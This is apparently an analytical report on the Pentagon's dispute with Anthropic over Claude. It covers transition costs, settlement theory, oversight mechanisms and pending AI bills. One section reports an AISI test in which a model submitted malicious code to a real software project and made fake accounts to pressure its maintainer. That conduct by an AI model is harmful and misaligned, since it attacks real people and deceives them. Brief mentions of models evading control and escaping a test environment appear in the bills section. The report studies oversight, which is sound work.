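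The move went faster than Saunders expected. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had reason to call the change a success, and he offered no measurements.

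Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison is weak evidence about the removal, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an inbox or run custom agents. Anthropic was still negotiating to join that platform when the talks failed.

These accounts describe staff losing time and finished work, but none describes an operation that failed because Claude was missing. The phase-out seems to have prevented the worst danger. Civilian agencies had less protection, although they had no quarrel with Anthropic. Records before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause any work that used Claude, and State Department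 staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP."

### What the removal cost contractors

Replacing Claude was harder for contractors than for the Pentagon, according to a brief that four industry trade associations (2026) filed with Judge Lin in June. The order covered how a company did its Pentagon work as well as what it delivered. Companies had used Claude to write code, test security and find software flaws, and often could not tell which lines of a finished product it had helped write. Some found no workable substitute for certain tasks. The associations wrote that replacing Claude would sometimes take at least six months of development and training to reach the same level of security.

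Davies had given contractors 180 days to certify that they had complied, but the associations said contracting officers wanted them to start within days or weeks. Companies also had to guess whether Hegseth's wider ban on "commercial activity" with Anthropic would return. The work the associations describe is plainly expensive, but its total cost is uncertain because they supported Anthropic's side and gave no figure.

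### Did the public argument cause the interruption?

Even if the Pentagon had parted with Anthropic quietly, it would have had to replace Claude in its own systems, which would have caused some of this disruption. But contractors could have kept using Claude as a tool, and civilian agencies would have had no reason to drop it. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, argues that a "quiet disengagement" would have given the Pentagon everything it said it needed. The additional disruption came from the decision to exclude Anthropic. The law would have let Hegseth do this without publicly explaining his reasons.

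Publicity made the interruption more likely only if it helped provoke the exclusion. Judge Lin found that it did, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. If Lin is right, developers have a practical reason to keep quiet, but only because officials broke the law when a developer spoke publicly, which is a poor reason for the public to prefer silence.

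Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in wartime, but the interruption came when the government removed Claude, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. Private arrangements can also interrupt work, as when the NSA's reported requests halted cryptography research for weeks.

### What a private settlement leaves undecided

Lawyers have long argued about whether disputes should be settled privately. In *Against Settlement* (1984), Yale law professor Owen Fiss objected to the growing enthusiasm for settling lawsuits. He argued that a poorer party may accept bad terms because it cannot afford to wait, and that the people who sign may lack authority to speak for everyone affected. If the deal later breaks down, a judge has no findings of fact to work from. The court also loses the chance to explain what the law requires, which Fiss considered its main job.

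The lack of findings would have mattered in the Pentagon dispute. If Michael and Amodei had signed the March 4 draft, nobody would have had to test Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, and that belief could have harmed their next negotiation.

A private contract also sets no precedent. If Anthropic had won a strict clause on bulk data, Google would have had to negotiate its own, perhaps without knowing that Anthropic's existed. And Amodei and Michael could not consent on behalf of the Americans whose data the clause concerned.

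Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied to Fiss in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that settlement need not mean giving up on justice, because people who have to live together can sometimes achieve justice by repairing their relationship. In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995), Carrie Menkel-Meadow added that parties can design solutions that a court has no power to order. Her point is strong here because neither Judge Lin nor the D.C. Circuit decided how the military may use Claude, and only Michael and Amodei came close to agreeing on the wording about bulk data.

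It is unclear whether such wording would have lasted. Anthropic's privately agreed limits survived the change of president in January 2025, but that autumn the new administration changed its mind and told the company to drop them. Senator Gary Peters complained that the administration was trying to break a contract it had signed.

Some secret arrangements last much longer. Western Union's informal sharing of cables with intelligence agencies lasted for decades because nobody who might have objected knew about it, and it ended after it was discovered. Secrecy can also hide changes in the terms. If the public never knew about a limit on surveillance, it will not notice when an agency and a developer remove that limit.

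### The advantage of bargaining often

Legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why private bargaining may favor one side. It distinguishes "one-shotters," such as an accident victim, from "repeat players," such as the insurance company that deals with thousands of them. The insurer knows what other claimants accepted, writes the standard forms and can build a reputation for toughness. It can also settle cases that might produce a rule against it and fight those likely to produce one in its favor.

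The Pentagon has several of these advantages over AI developers. It has negotiated with all the leading American companies and knows what each accepted. A developer knows mainly its own contract, and confidentiality keeps it from learning what the others accepted.

A large developer is a repeat player too, because it returns with each new model. Galanter expected two repeat players to settle most differences informally, since each values the other's future business. He thought this was less likely when fundamental values were at stake or when one party was the government, and both are true of Anthropic's dispute. A business can punish an ordinary partner by ending the relationship, but it cannot stop dealing with the government that regulates it.

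Galanter was writing mainly about courts, so going public does not remove the repeat player's advantage. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) later studied a century of decisions by 16 state supreme courts and found that stronger parties won more often, but only by a modest margin. Michael seems to have seen where the government had its best chance. In September, two weeks before the government won in the D.C. Circuit, he called that case "the more important one" and described the court as more oriented toward national security.

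That loss is the best evidence for a private settlement. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider, warning that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors," according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). Anthropic fought for its own rights, but the case has so far produced a ruling that the Pentagon can use against suppliers that had no part in it. A private deal in March would have spared those suppliers. Fiss, in preferring judgment, assumes that a public ruling is worth having, and a one-shotter has less reason to be confident of that.

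Galanter proposed that weaker parties organize so that they could bargain and sue as repeat players do. The trade associations did some of this when they filed their brief. They could do more if their members could compare contract clauses, but confidentiality may prevent that.

### Rules that came out of the rupture

The open break also led to a general rule outside the courts. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 orders the government to drop suppliers that restrict government use. "There's absolutely no question whatsoever, this comes from the Anthropic dispute," Jack Shanahan, the founder of Project Maven, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). The memorandum allows limited waivers, one of which may cover the NSA's use of Mythos. Suppliers now know before they bid what will happen if they insist on limits.

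The public rule in NSPM-11 is clearer than anything a private deal with Anthropic would have established, but it may not last. NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from President Biden, and the next president can replace it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told Breaking Defense that officials have to write the policy into each contract if they want it to last. The rule therefore depends on private documents. NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's contract cites.

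NSPM-11 may even have helped the two sides reconcile privately. Some administration officials thought it could give the Pentagon political cover to quietly retreat from its claims about Anthropic, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), citing Bloomberg. A general policy lets officials change course on one company without admitting a mistake.

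The rupture probably improved continuity of service in the longer run. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. With several suppliers on its classified systems, the Pentagon can lose one with less disruption. It had begun signing up other developers in 2025, so the rupture only sped up this change. Having several suppliers also weakens each developer's bargaining position.

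The break quickly led to proposals in Congress. By March 2, Representative Sam Liccardo was planning an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would bar federal agencies from retaliating against AI suppliers, and Senate Democrats were discussing a bill on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A statute would bind later administrations as well as this one. But neither proposal would protect anyone unless Congress passed it, while NSPM-11 needed only the president's signature.

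## Arrangements between secrecy and open conflict

Liccardo's amendment and the Senate Democrats' bill would change what an agency may do to a developer. Other arrangements affect who learns of a dispute and when. Most began outside AI, so they have been in use longer than anything developers and agencies have tried with each other.

| Arrangement | What comes out | To whom | Who can hold it back |
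|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing to Congress | Officials' account, sometimes with documents | Committee members, or only a few leaders | The officials who choose what to tell and whom |
| Inspector general's inquiry | Findings from records and interviews | The agency and Congress, often the public later | The agency's head in some security cases; the president, by firing the inspector |
| Advocate in the surveillance court | The government's legal case and some evidence | A cleared lawyer | The judge, by not appointing one |
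| Published terms with a classified annex | The rule, without the sensitive details | Everyone; the annex only to cleared readers | Whoever decides what goes into the annex |
| Disclosure with a deadline | A flaw's existence, then its details | The product's maker, then everyone | After the deadline, only a court |
| Separate accounts by both sides | Each side's version | Everyone | Each side, for its own version |
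| Evaluators inside a developer | Findings about models and safeguards | The evaluators, then everyone | The developer, through redactions |

### Briefings and inspectors general

Federal law requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For covert operations, the president can limit the briefing to eight congressional leaders. After September 11 the Bush administration similarly limited whom it told about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that, because he could not consult staff or a lawyer, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." The program continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in December 2005.

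A legislator briefed alone on an AI dispute would have the same difficulty, and would also need someone to explain the model. A briefing that includes committee staff and the developer's engineers is much more useful than one limited to eight leaders.

Under House and Senate rules, an intelligence committee can also vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. The House committee used this power in February 2018 to release a Republican memorandum criticizing FBI surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The Democrats' reply came out three weeks later, with redactions. Readers therefore saw one party's selection from the classified record before the other's, which is a risk whenever the majority controls what a committee releases.

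Inspectors general are better at establishing facts, as one did in the San Bernardino iPhone inquiry. The secretary of defense may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing certain sensitive matters, but both must then report this to Congress.

NSA staff and employees of the agency's contractors can take an "urgent concern" about classified activities to an inspector general, who can forward it toward the intelligence committees. This could help an AI developer's engineer who sees the agency breaking a contract's limits, but probably not one who thinks the limits are too weak, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

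Officials can obstruct this route too. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting intelligence director, on the Justice Department's advice, did not send it to Congress. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it after weeks of public pressure. In Pozen's terms, he had made a deep secret shallow, and that was enough to get the complaint to Congress. But an inspector general's independence depends partly on job security, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

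### Advocates in the surveillance court

Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has kept a list of outside lawyers who can obtain security clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one as an advocate unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. The advocate typically argues for privacy and civil liberties and sees the material that the judge considers relevant. Advocates have no client and cannot appeal on their own.

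They have changed at least one important practice. In 2018 the FBI wanted approval for its rules on searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. Advocates argued that the rules were inadequate, and Judge James Boasberg agreed, partly because the FBI did not keep separate records of those searches. In 2019 an appeals court upheld his ruling on the records. The FBI agreed to keep separate records and to write down its reasons before reading what a search found. The public learned all this in October 2019, a year after Boasberg ruled. Later opinions still described many improper searches.

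The weakness is that a judge has to notice when a case needs an advocate. The court approved surveillance of Page four times without appointing one. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An advocate might also have missed them, since most were facts the FBI had left out.

A similar lawyer with security clearance could have been useful in the D.C. Circuit, where the statute lets only the judges see any classified evidence against an excluded supplier. The lawyer could test that evidence for the judges without showing it to the company. But this arrangement requires a court case, and a developer that complies with a private request doesn't bring one.

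### Public rules with a classified annex

A government can publish a rule and keep its sensitive applications in a separate document. When Congress authorizes intelligence spending each year, it passes a public statute and lists the amounts in a classified schedule that legislators can read. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex, and a public framework listed forbidden uses, such as removing human control from a president's decisions about nuclear weapons.

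Outsiders could quote the framework and ask officials whether they were following it. They could not tell whether the annex qualified any of it.

Contracts would be easy to divide in the same way, because each classified contract already comes with a Pentagon form that lists which information is classified. A ban on tracking Americans with purchased data could go in the public part, and the names of databases and operations could go in the annex. OpenAI's partial publication worked differently, because the company chose which excerpts to release.

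An annex would be more trustworthy if the public part stated that nothing in the annex loosens the public terms, and if an overseer with security clearance confirmed this, since outsiders can't check it themselves.

### Disclosure with a deadline

Software researchers have a well-tested way to keep a secret temporarily. They report a security flaw privately to the product's maker and set a date after which they may publish it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker releases a repair in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the repair.

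The deadline gives the software maker a reason to fix the flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. The team was evaluating its own policy, but it had dates for each flaw.

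A rigid deadline can also do harm. In January 2015 Google published details of a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to fix it, and Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk. Google soon added a short grace period for software makers that had a fix scheduled.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial closer to what an AI dispute needs. About a week after reporting a flaw, it discloses the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Everyone can then see that a problem exists and how long the maker has had to deal with it, and attackers get little help.

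Courts can still intervene. In 2013, after Volkswagen sued, an English judge temporarily barred researchers from publishing a paper on how to defeat a chip that stops thieves from starting cars. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed. This suggests that the parties might have agreed on the deletion much sooner if someone had been responsible for reviewing the paper.

A deadline for disclosing full details works well for a flaw that its maker can repair, but poorly for a mathematical attack on encryption. For the NSA's reported requests, a sensible deadline would require disclosure of the pause's existence, its scope and the agency that asked for it, but not of the attacks.

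### Two accounts of one test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute and Anthropic each published a description of the incident in October.

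The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that nobody was harmed. When its staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

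Both organizations had something to explain, because one had set up the test and the other had trained the model. They gave separate accounts instead of a joint statement, so each account could reveal what the other left out, and neither organization needed the other's agreement on every sentence. The public still waited about three months for the accounts.

The institute and Anthropic were partners investigating a failure, and both wanted to prevent another. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic also published separate accounts, in which they mostly argued about each other's motives. Separate accounts are most useful when both sides hold the same technical record. In a contract dispute, each side could attach the last draft it had offered, which would have shown readers in March how small the remaining difference over bulk data was.

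### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

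OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its redaction rule appears broader than Anthropic's, since a company can consider almost anything confidential.

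Both arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but a review that METR published on October 20 suggests how redaction can work. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehavior low. It also reported that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers learned this without seeing the examples, but a redaction rule that also covered the evaluator's conclusions would have kept it from them.

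The same design could work for disputes with the government. A small group of cleared reviewers, appointed before any dispute starts, could read both sides' drafts and letters. They could then report whether each side described the dispute accurately and whether officials had asked for something without a legal order. Either side could redact operational details but would have to mark and explain each redaction, and any delay would have a limit.

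The agency would have to take part. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic let them in, but a company cannot admit anyone to classified negotiations without the government's permission. Reviewers would also need money and access that neither side could withdraw after an unwelcome report. Officials are nonetheless starting to expect outside review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

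### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the government a formal way to stop a dangerous model, but none was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

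The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) contains a detailed replacement for private phone calls between officials and developers. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

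The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require written reasons, last 90 days and need new findings for each renewal. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, and violating one could cost up to $10 million a day.

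Under the bill, final orders would become public, with redactions that the secretary has to justify, but provisional orders would not. Developers would publish a report on each new model, but could defer it for a confidential national security deployment. They would report serious safety incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, and Congress would get anonymized totals once a year. Assessments by licensed outside reviewers would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, promoted it by arguing that a recent escape from a test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The government would learn about such an escape within 72 hours if it amounted to a loss of control, but the public might never learn which company was involved.

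Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the administration already does, a view that fits reports that officials have held models back. A developer can at least identify a refused license and contest it. Whether customers and voters learn of the refusal depends on whether it must be published, since a licensing office can work as privately as an adviser who phones a developer. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who evaluate risks, report them and "ensure transparency."

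The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them, and the secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, more transparency from developers, and due process. The evaluators would give officials direct knowledge of a model, making them less dependent on the company's account. But the evaluators would report to the government, which would be a party to any dispute over the model's release. Emergency powers would begin almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months, so the government could stop a model before most of the outside checks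 existed.

Developers are trying to shape the procedure too. Anthropic, which argued publicly for limits on the Pentagon, privately circulated to lawmakers its own draft bill on the limits that would apply to itself. Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now.

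### A request to withhold a model

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an official believes it could help criminals shut down hospital computers. If the official calls the developer and the developer agrees to wait, perhaps a dozen people know about it. The table shows what would happen instead under the July text of the FRONTIER Act and under a voluntary agreement that borrows Project Zero's notice and 90-day deadline.

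| Day | Emergency order | Request with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the order and its preliminary basis | The developer receives a written request with reasons |
| 3 | Four congressional committees have the order, with a classified annex if necessary | No one else |
| 7 | No one else | Everyone learns that the model is on hold, who asked, and the deadline |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, where it sees the information behind the order | No one else |
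| 40 | The latest date for a decision after that hearing | No one else |
| 45 | The order lapses, or a final order has replaced it and everyone can read a redacted version | No one else |
| 90 | The final order may still be in force, and a court may be reviewing it | Either side may publish the reasons, without details that would help an attacker |

The order protects the developer better because the government has to show its evidence and carry the burden of proof, although a court generally could not review the order until it became final. With the deadline, the public finds out much earlier, but a notice naming a suspended model would set off speculation of the kind that followed the NSA's encryption warning. The agency could also classify its request and prevent the developer from publishing on day 90, so it would have to give up that option in advance.

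If the secretary cancels a provisional order early, the bill makes the written cancellation public, but if the order simply runs out, only the committees must be told. The bill requires the secretary to cancel the order once the danger has passed, but an official who wants to avoid publicity has a reason to delay. Commerce's restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days, well within the provisional period.

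Now suppose the official's real concern is instead that the model finds flaws an intelligence agency would like to exploit before anyone repairs them. Under the bill, the secretary would have to send Congress a description of an imminent catastrophe that does not exist. It would go to the two committees that handle commerce and the two that handle the courts, but not to the intelligence and armed services committees, whose members would be most likely to recognize the real motive.

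The official could still ignore the procedure and telephone the developer, which might comply. But if the bill became law, a developer that preferred to release its model could ask for an order, and the official would have to justify one in writing or drop the request.
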